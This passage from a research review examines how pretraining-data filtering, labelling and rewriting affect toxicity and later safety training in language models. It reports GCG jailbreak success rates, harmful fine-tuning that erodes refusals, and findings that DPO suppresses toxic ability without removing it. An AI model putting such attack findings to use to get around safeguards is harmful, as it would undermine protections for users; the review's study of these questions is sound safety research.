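No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared toxic generation in models that differ only in whether their training text passed the DCLM or FineWeb-Edu classifier. Several came close, including *SmolLM2* (2025), which compares two models trained on 350 billion tokens each, one from FineWeb-Edu and one from DCLM, but only on knowledge and reasoning. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on academic questions, and the DCLM model did better on HellaSwag and common sense. Because both models were trained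 on filtered text, toxicity scores would show which corpus leads to less toxic output but not the effect of either filter.

Some developers nevertheless rely on the assumption. *Apertus* (2025) documents an open multilingual model whose developers did not run their toxicity filter on FineWeb-Edu or on DCLM-Edu, a subset of DCLM selected with the same educational classifier, because they considered the education-related prompt behind that classifier selective enough. They may be right, but an audit showing little toxic text in the two corpora would have been a far better reason to skip the filter.

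### The missing experiment

A proper test would cross the two filters, giving four versions of the same corpus:

| | No toxicity filter | Toxicity filter |
|---|---|---|
| No quality filter | A | B |
| Quality filter | C | D |

If each letter is the average rate of toxic generation in that condition, the effect of the quality filter is (C + D)/2 − (A + B)/2. The value of (D − B) − (C − A) shows whether that effect changes once a toxicity filter has removed the worst pages. Condition D, which uses both filters, matters most in practice, but the 2023 ablations did not include it.

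All the models should train on the same number of tokens without repeating any. If each model trains on 100 billion tokens, and a quality filter keeps 10% of the text and a toxicity filter keeps 80% of that, the starting corpus needs at least 1.25 trillion tokens. FineWeb has 15 trillion. *Deep Ignorance* comes close to this design for a different kind of filter. Its filtered and unfiltered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on 550 billion tokens, and the filtered ones needed only slightly more than one pass through their data.

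Each condition needs several seeds. Suppose the standard deviation of toxic generation between seeds is 3% of its average. Five seeds per condition, or 20 models in all, would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on the quality filter's relative effect, usually enough to distinguish +4% from zero. The margin on the difference between the two effects would be twice as large. Pretraining 20 one-billion-parameter models would take about a quarter of the computing power that Longpre and colleagues used for their 28.

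Two judges should score the continuations, and neither should be the classifier that filtered the corpus. Because Perspective is closing, one could be an open classifier with fixed weights. The other could be a language model given a written definition of toxicity. *TriEval* (2026) takes this approach because an outside service can change between versions. People should also rate a sample from every condition without knowing which model wrote it. The researchers should report results for each set of prompts separately and test recognition with and without fine-tuning.

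Part of this experiment needs no new pretraining. *DataDecide* (2025) describes a public collection of models trained on 25 corpora, including versions of DCLM, FineWeb and C4, some of which differ in their filtering. Chang and colleagues used the largest models in the collection, which have three seeds per corpus. Where two corpora differ only in a quality filter, anyone could give the models trained on them the same prompts and compare how often the continuations are toxic.

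## Testing whether a cleaner base model is harder to make safe

Most of the experiments described so far measured toxicity in base models, but most people use models that have had safety training. A filter that makes a base model less toxic would be a poor choice if it made safety training less effective. Some researchers argue that filtering does this. In their view, a model trained on very little toxic text represents toxicity only vaguely, so later training can't suppress it without disturbing other things the model has learned.

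If a cleaner base model is harder to make safe, a developer who cares mainly about the finished model should leave some toxic text in the corpus. There is some evidence for this claim for offensive language, but much less for dangerous knowledge, where filtering seems to help.

### Early reasons for keeping toxic text

Meta chose not to remove toxic text from the pretraining data for its Llama 2 models. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that unfiltered data may help a base model do better at tasks such as detecting hate speech, and that it lowers the risk of accidentally filtering out some demographic groups. The paper adds that models trained on less aggressively filtered data "required fewer examples to achieve reasonable safety-alignment", as we would expect if cleaner base models are harder to make safe. But this is a remark in a discussion of benchmark scores, and the models may have differed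 in other ways. Llama 2's base models also did no better than others on toxicity, and the paper suggests light filtering as a possible reason.

Six months later, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined the internals of a medium-sized version of GPT-2 to see what later training does to toxicity. They trained a probe, a linear classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones, which it did with 94% accuracy. They searched the model's weights for vectors (lists of numbers) that pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe, and found many that made insults and obscenities more likely. Subtracting one of these vectors while the model generated text cut its toxicity score on 1,199 difficult prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

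Next they trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of later training. DPO uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, it adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

**−log σ(β log(*p*₊/*r*₊) − β log(*p*₋/*r*₋))**

*p*₊ is the probability that the model now gives the preferred continuation, and *r*₊ is the probability that the original model gave it. The other two terms are the corresponding probabilities for the rejected continuation. σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the developer sets. The quantity falls as the preferred continuation becomes more likely than it was under the original model and the rejected one becomes less likely.

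Training the model with DPO to prefer non-toxic continuations lowered the toxicity score to 0.208, but the vectors that promote insults hardly changed. Tiny adjustments throughout the model kept its activations away from the regions that trigger those vectors. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the ability to produce toxic text without removing it, and they could easily restore the toxic behavior.

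If later training can't remove what a model has learned about toxicity, it may be better for the model to learn it well, so that developers can control it precisely. But if later training only bypasses an ability, that ability can return, which is a reason to have the model learn less about toxicity in the first place. The experiment had no cleaner model for comparison, so it doesn't show which approach is better.

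Its result may also be specific to DPO. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a training method designed to erase toxic features, and reports that the method withstood attempts to train the toxicity back in. The tests used only two small models, GPT-2 and Gemma-2B. If the method also works on large models, leaving toxic text in the corpus would be less risky.

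### How rare features could come to overlap with others

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025, not the Li and colleagues who built DCLM) makes the fullest case for keeping toxic text. Its explanation starts from the idea that a model represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with 1,024 numbers has room for only 1,024 directions at right angles to one another. A language model probably represents far more features than that, so some of their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

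Activation steering shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction while it generates text, so overlap between directions matters. If the direction for toxicity lay close to the one for informal speech, steering the model away from toxicity would also steer it away from informal speech, and a strong enough shift would make its writing stilted or incoherent.

Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its overlap with whichever other feature is closest to it:

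**entanglement of feature *i* = the largest |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other features *j***

Each *v* is a vector of length 1 in a feature's direction. The product *v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ is 0 if the directions are at right angles, 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are opposite. The measure ignores the sign because steering along one direction disturbs an opposite feature as much as an identical one. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, shifting the activations by 10 units along its direction also moves them 8 units along the nearest feature's direction, compared with 2 units at an entanglement of 0.2.

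The researchers expected rare features to be more entangled than common ones, and tested this on toy models. The training data came from three Markov chains, random processes in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. All three chains used the same four symbols, which gave 12 features by the researchers' count, and each model had only four dimensions to represent them. The researchers made one chain rarer than the others and trained 10 models at each level of rarity. The rare chain's features were more entangled than the rest, and the gap shrank as that chain supplied more of the data.

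Some of the overlap in this experiment was unavoidable. For *N* features in *M* dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by √((*N* − *M*)/((*N* − 1)*M*)) or more, which is 0.43 for the toy model. When *N* is very large, this minimum is close to 1/√*M*, or about 0.03 for a layer with 1,024 dimensions, so features in a real model can overlap far less. They may still overlap more than they have to, since even the common features in the toy model had an entanglement of about 0.8. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy model, so their experiment can't show how entangled toxicity is in a language model.

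### Adding 4chan posts to C4

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model design with a billion parameters, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. They treated C4 as completely clean and 4chan as completely toxic. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models with different random seeds at each level, 12 in all. They kept the amount of C4 text constant, so the total grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They describe the 25% share as deliberately exaggerated.

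The added text did little harm to general ability. Average accuracy on eight standard benchmarks stayed between 51% and 52%. The models also got steadily better at classifying passages as toxic or non-toxic when given four worked examples in the prompt. This is consistent with the 2023 recognition results and shows that the effect doesn't depend on fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues then tried several ways of reducing toxic generation. The simplest was to prompt the model for respectful output. They also steered the model by training a probe on each of its 384 attention heads (the components that carry information from one token to another) and shifting the activations of the 30 heads whose probes performed best, at one of three strengths. Finally, they tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good answers to sample requests, and DPO. They used general-purpose datasets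 for both, not examples chosen to reduce toxicity.

They used 3,000 prompts each from Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the continuations with Perspective on a scale from 0 to 100. This table compares the models trained on C4 alone with those trained with 10% 4chan text:

| | Toxigen, C4 only | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
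| No intervention | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The base models trained with 4chan text were more toxic than the C4 models, but after every intervention they were less toxic than the C4 models given the same treatment. The gap after supervised fine-tuning is only about two points, which could easily be chance with two seeds. The gaps after the other interventions are much larger.

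Steered toxicity was lowest with 10% 4chan text and rose at higher proportions, though it stayed below that of the C4 models. After DPO, the Toxigen score was 26.9 at 15% and 29.3 at 20%. This rise doesn't follow from the entanglement argument alone, since more toxic text should keep making the direction clearer. Perhaps the gain in clarity levels off while the base model keeps getting more toxic, leaving more toxicity for later training to suppress.

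### What the probes found

Li and colleagues also used probes to check whether the 4chan text had improved the model's representation of toxicity. They gave 8,960 Toxigen passages to a model trained on C4 alone and to one trained with 25% 4chan text, then compared how well a probe on each attention head separated toxic passages from the rest. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 4chan text, with a 95% interval of 0.67 to 1.18. That model also had more heads with highly accurate probes, and steering relies on the heads where the probes are most accurate.

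This shows that the representation is slightly clearer, but doesn't show that it is less entangled. A probe can accurately separate toxic text from harmless text even if its direction is close to another feature's. The comparison also used the 25% model, although steering had already become less effective by that point. If probe accuracy determined how well steering works, the rebound above 10% would be hard to explain.

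Some of the overlap may have remained. Li and colleagues listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction and counted about 6 toxic ones for the C4 model and 11 for the 4chan model. The 4chan model's list also includes "Jew" and "Jews", and the C4 model's list includes "Gay". Steering either model away from toxicity might therefore also make it avoid harmless mentions of these groups, which would not show up in the toxicity scores.

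### Comparing the models at equal loss

Steering damages a model's general ability to predict text, so a fair comparison has to account for this damage. Li and colleagues measured it with the model's loss on ordinary web text, where higher is worse. Strong steering raised the loss from 2.60 to 2.88 for the C4 models and from 2.62 to 3.23 for the 10% models. Perplexity rose by a factor of 1.3 for the C4 models and 1.8 for the 10% models.

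A less entangled direction should have led to less damage. The same nominal strength may shift the activations further in one model than in the other, though, so it is better to compare the models at points where their loss is equal. Drawing straight lines between the published results gives these estimates:

| Loss | Toxigen, C4 only | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
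|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5 | 16.3 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
| 2.72 | 28.3 | 13.4 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| 2.85 | 21.4 | 8.2 | 14.7 | 14.3 |
| 2.88 | 19.8 | 7.8 | 13.3 | 13.7 |

The models trained with 4chan text keep a large advantage throughout on Toxigen, but on RealToxicityPrompts their initial lead of about four points disappears. The prompts may explain the difference. Toxigen's toxic prompts target minority groups, as does much of the abuse on this 4chan board, while RealToxicityPrompts covers a broader range of web text. The added posts may have taught the models a clear direction for this kind of hostility but not for toxicity in general.

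The DPO results are the best support for the claim. The models trained with 4chan text ended up less toxic than the C4 models on both sets of prompts, without a larger increase in loss, since DPO raised the loss by 0.11 for both sets of models. DPO also resembles real safety training more than steering does. Oddly, it barely helped the C4 models, which scored slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning. With preference data that dealt directly with toxicity, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment, the C4 models might have improved much more and the gap might have been smaller.

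The jailbreak results are weaker. Li and colleagues used an automated attack called GCG, which searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded on 80% of 200 requests for the C4 model and 82% for the 10% model. With strong steering, those rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The 7.5-point gap between the models under strong steering has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it could be due to chance. The 10% model's loss was also much higher in that setting, and a model that writes less coherently may fail to give a usable harmful answer for that reason alone.

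### Why this is not a test of quality filtering

Both sets of models were trained on the same C4 text, already filtered by C4's quality rules and word list. Li and colleagues added toxic text to that corpus without running a quality filter or varying a toxicity filter, so their results don't show how either filter would affect later training. A filter removes scattered pages of many kinds, while they added a large block of posts from a single forum.

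4chan differs from C4 in style as well as toxicity. Its posts are short, informal and conversational, and C4 has relatively little text like that. The models may have become easier to steer because they had learned to recognize 4chan's style, and steering moved them away from it. Training another set of models with the same amount of text from a polite forum would have controlled for the extra tokens and helped rule out this explanation.

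The "clean" corpus was not completely clean. By the broad measure that Mendu and colleagues used, 2.1% of pages in C4 and 3.9% of pages in FineWeb are toxic. Real corpora therefore seem to lie near the low end of the range that Li and colleagues tested, where the only results are for 0% and 5%.

The DPO results give a rough idea of how much a quality filter could matter if the claim is true. Raising the share of 4chan text from 0% to 10% lowered the Toxigen score by 11.4 points, or about 1.1 points per percentage point. In the earlier worked example, a quality filter raised the toxic share of a corpus from 4% to 4.8%. If ordinary toxic pages had the same effect as 4chan text, that increase would lower the score by about one point, which is too small to justify choosing one quality filter over another. A strict toxicity filter that removed nearly all toxic pages could make a larger difference.

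The experiment is also small by current standards. The models in *Deep Ignorance* have almost seven times as many parameters and were trained on more than 20 times as much text. The effect might shrink in larger models, because they have more dimensions to separate features and are trained on far more toxic examples even when the toxic share is low. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the best proportion of toxic text by experiment.

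### Models trained on filtered text

Maini and colleagues came closer to testing a filter. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on a mixture that included FineWeb-Edu, so the web text had already passed a quality filter. They trained one model on the ordinary data and another only on text with a safety score of 0, the safest level. Both models then had the same safety training, followed by fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which often weakens refusals even though the problems are harmless. Afterward, harmful requests succeeded 38.8% of the time with the ordinary model and 43.8% with the one trained on the safest text.

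Maini and colleagues attribute the difference to the second model never having seen unsafe patterns. That may be right, but their filter removed far more than toxic text. It could remove a page for mild profanity or unqualified medical advice, and losing so much varied text might weaken a model in other ways. A five-point gap between two single models is also small, given how much refusal rates vary between identical pretraining runs.

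The timing of the test also matters. Right after safety training, the ordinary model and the one with the group's full set of safety measures both complied with almost no harmful requests. Those measures included rewritten versions of unsafe pages, and adding the rewritten text more than made up for the loss from filtering. So if filtering does cause a problem, it may affect how long the effects of safety training last rather than whether the training works at first. Developers may also be able to fix it without putting the original abusive text back.

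*Deep Ignorance* tested two of these models further, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one. It was also much easier to attack with a prompt containing several examples of a model complying with harmful requests. This supports the claim, although both models are small and the paper warns against assuming that large ones would behave the same way.

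*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) also suggests that the content of pretraining text affects how well refusals last. For the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, some models were trained on a safety corpus and others on ordinary web text. After the same later training, the models trained on the safety corpus lost less of their tendency to refuse. Their erosion score on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, was 7.2, compared with 11.8 for the others. The study did not vary the amount of toxic text, but it suggests that a model can benefit from material about safety as well as from raw abuse.

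### Offensive language and dangerous knowledge

Filtering has worked much better against dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, the strictest filter removed the documents that contained terms linked to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining set. Accuracy fell from 43.2% to 34.7% on questions about that subject that a model could not answer from the answer options alone, where chance would give 25%. General ability did not fall. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as models protected only by later training.

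The researchers also applied circuit breaking to the filtered models, a form of later training that scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text. The combination resisted some attacks better than either method alone, so in this domain a cleaner base model was not harder to make safe. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and no combination of defenses withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

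*Deep Ignorance* offers an explanation for the conflict with the results on toxic text. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so removing them can leave the model ignorant of it. Toxicity and willingness to comply with harmful requests are tendencies that need little precise knowledge, and a model can learn them from many kinds of text.

The explanation is still a hypothesis, but it would account for why filtering fails differently in the two cases. A model that has no information about making a pathogen dangerous will probably give a useless answer even when it does not refuse. An insult needs no expertise, and a model trained only on novels and news reports has seen most of the necessary words. A user can supply the rest in the prompt.

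Research on removing abilities after pretraining suggests the same conclusion. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that a method like those used to remove factual knowledge worked poorly on toxicity. It attributes this to toxicity being spread across many of the model's layers.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether filtering makes refusal training harder. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and pretrained 1.8-billion-parameter models on different versions of FineWeb-Edu. One version left out medical documents. Another kept them but replaced each medical token with a placeholder, and a third let the model read the medical tokens without learning to predict them. They then trained every model to refuse health questions while answering other requests normally.

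The model trained with placeholders refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused other requests no more often than before. The model that could read the medical tokens did slightly worse than the unfiltered one on health questions. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so it became less useful without getting much better at telling the two apart.

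Rathi and Radford see no contradiction between their results and the findings on toxicity. They think a model trained with placeholders needs only to distinguish words it has learned from words it has not, whereas recognizing toxic text depends on how the words are used, because nearly all of them also appear in harmless training passages. The filtered models showed the same limit within medicine, since they could recognize medical text but had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

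The poor result for document filtering is some evidence for the original claim, since quality and toxicity filters usually remove whole documents too. Probes could identify medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, yet refusal training on the document-filtered model still went wrong. The slightly better probe accuracy that Li and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that later training will work better.

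### Evidence that less exposure reduces offensive output

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) provides evidence against the idea that exposing a model to toxic text and then training it further always gives the least toxic model. Its method identifies the training tokens that contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence during training. The paper reports up to 10 times less toxicity than in an untreated model, and up to 3 times less than with methods such as DPO. These are best cases, and they don't show how the treated models would respond to further safety training.

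The most careful experiment on the amount of unsafe training data used models that generate images. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same design on collections in which between 0% and 9.6% of the images were unsafe, for example because they showed violence or nudity. They then generated 10,000 images with each model, mostly from prompts designed to produce unsafe ones:

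| Unsafe training images | Unsafe generated images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Unsafe output rose with every increase in unsafe training data, and removing the unsafe images did not measurably reduce image quality. The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. When the researchers kept the same 96,000 unsafe images but cut the training set from about 8 million images to 1 million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. This is another reason to judge a text filter by the share of toxic text left after filtering.

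The model that had seen no images labelled unsafe still produced unsafe images for 16.6% of prompts. Fine-tuning it on a small set of entirely safe images eroded its advantage, raising its rate by 8.7 percentage points, more than for any other model of the same scale. However, Friedrich and colleagues lowered the filtered model's original rate from 16.6% to 9.6% by giving it a text encoder (the part that processes the prompt) with built-in safety training. Filtering and the added safety measure therefore worked together, contrary to what one would expect if clean training data generally interfered with later safeguards.

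Image models may differ from language models in this respect, and the safer encoder was in place during training instead of being added afterward. The study's models also had no safety training of the kind that teaches a language model to refuse. The study therefore weakens the general argument that models need unsafe examples to be safe, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim about toxic text.

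### A direct test of the claim

To test that claim, researchers would give the same safety training to several base models that differ only in the toxicity filter applied to their pretraining data, then compare the models' toxicity and loss. The toxic share of the data should stay within the range of real corpora, from almost nothing to about 4%. Researchers should also vary the number of safety examples, because Meta remarked of Llama 2 that less filtered models needed fewer of them. The drawback is modest if filtered models can reach the same level of safety with twice as many examples, but much more serious if they never reach it or lose it more quickly during later fine-tuning.

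Part of the test may be possible for quality filters using models that Chang and colleagues have already safety-trained. Where two of their corpora differ only in a quality filter, comparing how often the models trained on them fail to refuse would give a first estimate of how the filter affects later safety training.

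## Choosing what to do with toxic text

A developer who has built a corpus with a quality filter can leave the remaining toxic text alone, remove it, label it, rewrite it, or penalize the model for learning it. Researchers have tested all of these approaches, but not together on one corpus, and some counted toxic continuations while others counted how often a model complied with harmful requests. Comparisons within a single study are therefore the most useful, especially those between an approach and plain filtering.

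### Relying on the quality filter alone

Training on the quality-filtered corpus without a separate toxicity filter requires the fewest resources, since the developer discards no further text and makes no second pass over the corpus. The only extra work is auditing a sample before training.

The evidence for relying on a quality filter to deal with toxic text is indirect. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) notes that selecting educational pages is associated with lower toxicity, and the Apertus developers used an educational filter for part of their corpus. However, the quality filter in the 2023 ablations seems to have increased toxic generation.

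Maini and colleagues took most of their web text from FineWeb-Edu, so their experiment shows what an educational filter can leave behind. They turned harmful requests into passages for a base model to complete. A model trained without further safety measures gave harmful completions for 44% of them, compared with 11% for a model trained with their full set of measures. They trained no model on unfiltered web text for comparison, so the educational filter may have helped, but it did not produce a safe base model.

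More accurate quality classifiers may even keep more toxic text. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, compares several classifiers on a small set of pages chosen to expose their mistakes, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored 0.52, DCLM's scored 0.65 and Reflection's own scored 0.91. Well-written pages on taboo subjects presumably count as good, so a more accurate classifier keeps more of them, including some that are toxic.

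Reflection sorted its English web text into twenty tiers by quality, kept the top nine, and trained on the best pages about twice. Repeating pages can change the toxic share of the training text. Suppose half of a corpus is 5% toxic and appears twice in training, while the other half is 3% toxic and appears once. The corpus is 4% toxic, but the training text is 4.3% toxic. An auditor should therefore count each page as many times as it appears in training.

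The main danger of relying on the quality filter is that the developer gets no warning when it fails, because benchmark scores can improve while the share of toxic text rises.

### Adding a toxicity filter

Here the developer also scores the text for toxicity, removes what scores above a threshold, and replaces it with clean text. If both filters use fixed thresholds, their order doesn't affect which pages remain, so it makes sense to start with the filter that uses less compute.

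Reflection does something similar for Beam. Besides using quality classifiers, it filters out "not safe for work" content, which usually means sexual material, and scrubs sensitive personal information. In its section on safety filtering, Reflection doesn't report how much it removed or include an ablation, but it promises filters for individual harms in future.

Reflection's account of its safety training is much longer. The finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones, but these figures don't show how much the filter contributed. Other developers' practices vary, and some of their reports don't describe any way of removing harmful text.

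In the 2023 ablations, a toxicity filter greatly reduced toxic generation but made the model somewhat worse at recognizing toxic text. *IF-GUIDE* also tests what happens when developers filter the data first and detoxify the model later. It trained small, 160-million-parameter models on a billion tokens of OpenWebText. It filtered some copies of the corpus with a word list or with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, and replaced the removed text.

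They then applied one of two later methods. The first was DPO, using pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. The second, reward-augmented decoding (RAD), uses another model to make toxic tokens less likely as the first model writes. These are the percentages of prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts:

| | No later method | DPO | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 56.0 | 33.0 | 9.4 |
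| Word list | 39.0 | 22.8 | 5.6 |
| Toxicity classifier | 30.4 | 19.4 | 4.0 |

The filtered models were less toxic at the start and remained so after both methods. The 4chan experiment had the opposite result after DPO, possibly because that experiment used general preference data instead of pairs directly about toxicity. DPO was slightly less effective on the model trained with the classifier filter, cutting toxic generation by 36% instead of 41%, but this difference was much too small to cancel the filter's initial advantage.

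The models are very small, and Detoxify both filtered the text and scored the output, so the true advantage of filtering may be smaller than measured. Still, these results support filtering first for a developer who plans to train against toxic output directly.

A toxicity filter misses politely worded hatred, removes harmless text about some groups, and can weaken the trained model's ability to recognize toxic text. It may also do little to make the model refuse harmful requests, which is a separate problem from insults and slurs.

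### Keeping toxic text and labelling it

Labelling toxic text lets a model learn from it while also learning that it is toxic. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of label. They cut a corpus into passages of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective; 4.1% scored 0.5 or more.

The MEDA method puts "toxicity: 0.5" in front of a toxic passage and "toxicity: 0.1" in front of one that scored below 0.1. The INST method uses a sentence instead, such as "This is a non-toxic post." Both methods leave some toxic passages, some clean passages and everything that scored in between unlabelled, so the model also learns to write without a label. Once the model is in use, the developer puts the non-toxic label in front of each prompt.

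For comparison, the researchers trained models on a filtered corpus in which clean passages replaced the toxic 4.1%. The table shows the reduction in the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. The first column averages four models with 357 million or 1.3 billion parameters.

| | Smaller models | 8.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered corpus | 17% | 20% |
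| MEDA, no label on the prompt | 11% | not tested |
| MEDA, non-toxic label on the prompt | 54% | not tested |
| INST, no label on the prompt | 8% | 13% |
| INST, non-toxic label on the prompt | 61% | 70% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from putting the label on the prompt. Without the label, both methods did worse than filtering. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add the label every time, but a company that releases the weights can't make anyone add it. Users can also ask for toxic text by writing the toxic label, as Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge.

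The filter in this comparison was mild, and a much stricter one might have matched INST. Replacing 8.1% of the passages in a corpus for one of the smaller models cut toxic generation by 31%, and an even stricter threshold cut it by 37%, compared with 59% for INST with its label on the same model. The researchers did not go beyond that threshold because they would have had trouble finding enough clean text to replace what they removed.

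They also tested recognition by showing each model 32 labelled examples and asking it to classify offensive remarks. The untreated smaller models scored between 50 and 54, where 50 is guessing, so small changes in their scores mean little. The 8.3-billion-parameter model scored 54.7 without treatment, 61.0 with filtering and 61.7 with INST. Labelling therefore preserved recognition, and so did filtering, contrary to the 2023 ablations. Six points is a surprisingly large gain from replacing 4% of the text, and some of it may be chance because there was only one model per method.

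In another test, recognition fell by 8% when the researchers removed whole toxic documents without replacing them. This is weak evidence of harm, because if this model started near 50, like the others of its size, the drop would leave it worse than guessing.

Labelling takes about as much work as filtering, because both require scoring the whole corpus for toxicity. Labelling keeps all the text, but each label takes up a little space in the training passage. Labels are also only as accurate as the classifier that assigns them, so a classifier that marks harmless mentions of gay people as toxic would teach the model the same mistake.

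Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) developed a more general version called conditional training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. Each piece of text is labelled by how well it fits human preferences. The model learns to predict the text given its label, and the developer then asks for text with the good label. According to Maini and colleagues, this led to less toxicity than fine-tuning after pretraining did in models with around 100 million parameters. Maini and colleagues extended the idea by placing warning markers inside unsafe passages, as the last step in a method that relies mostly on rewriting text.

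### Rewriting toxic text

Rewriting is meant to keep the information in a harmful page while removing the harm. Maini and colleagues left pages with a safety score of 0 unchanged. They used an 8-billion-parameter language model to rewrite pages scored 1 to 3 as classroom lectures, podcasts and other formats that explain what is sensitive about the subject.

Pages scored 4 or 5 become conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why. The language model then turns these conversations into articles with a moral lesson.

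The researchers also insert a special marker at random points in unsafe passages, up to 5% of the passage's length, so the model learns to predict the marker near unsafe text. At each step of generation, a search program compares several possible continuations by how likely the marker is to come next, and discards the half where it is most likely.

The researchers measured the effect of each part with the test described earlier, in which they tried harmful requests after fine-tuning the models on school mathematics:

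| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Full recipe, with markers | 8.4% |

Filtering alone was the only step that raised the rate, though the five-point rise could be chance. Each later addition lowered the rate by a larger amount. Maini and colleagues credit the moral lessons with the largest gain, but in their own figures the lessons lowered the rate by 5.1 points, the least of any addition, while adding refusals lowered it by 8.5 points.

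The order of the steps makes their effects hard to separate. No model in the table had refusals added to the ordinary data, so the results can't show whether removing the original unsafe pages helped. Because the markers label unsafe passages, the most successful model presumably trained on some of the text that the filter had removed.

A marker seems to work best if it is included in pretraining. When the researchers introduced it only in fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. That model apparently also lacked the rewritten pages and refusals, so timing can't explain the whole gap between 30% and 8.4%. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* varied the timing and found that models benefited when the interventions started at the beginning of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

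Average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks was 42.8% with ordinary data and 42.9% with rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons. The effect on helpfulness is less certain. In their introduction, Maini and colleagues mention a modest increase in unnecessary refusals, but they report no such increase when they describe the test, which used 300 harmless requests that sound harmful.

Rewriting takes much more computation than filtering. By the usual estimates, generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on one takes about 6. Generating the 100 billion rewritten tokens would therefore have taken about as much computation as training the group's 1.7-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens, not counting the computation for processing the original pages. The group has released the rewritten text, so other developers can avoid some of this computation.

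Rewriting a page can also lose or change facts. The rewritten Duluth postcard page, a conversation between a parent and child, opens without naming the city or the year. It also mentions people hanging from trees, although the original caption mentions no trees. A child learning history from a model trained on this page could pick up the invented detail. Developers who rewrite text should compare a sample of rewritten pages with the originals, as well as checking that the new pages are safe.

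Other recent work also finds that improving the training text can do more than removing parts of it. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) cleans toxic text before training instead of discarding it, and reports that the resulting models are much less toxic but write slightly worse. It lists more thorough human evaluation as future work. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied a different kind of text, discussion of AI systems that misbehave, and found that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved systems improved the trained models more than filtering that discussion out. It suggests combining such additions with selective filtering. This seems sensible for toxic text too, although the study did not test it.

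### Penalizing toxic text during training

The most direct way to reduce the influence of toxic text is to find the tokens that make a model toxic and train the model not to predict them. *IF-GUIDE* does this with influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if training gave more weight to a particular piece of text.

The method starts with 10,000 toxic examples and a set of harmless ones. It gives each token in the training text this score:

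**score = −(*g*ₜₒₓ − *g*ₛₐ𝒻ₑ) · *H*⁻¹∇*L***

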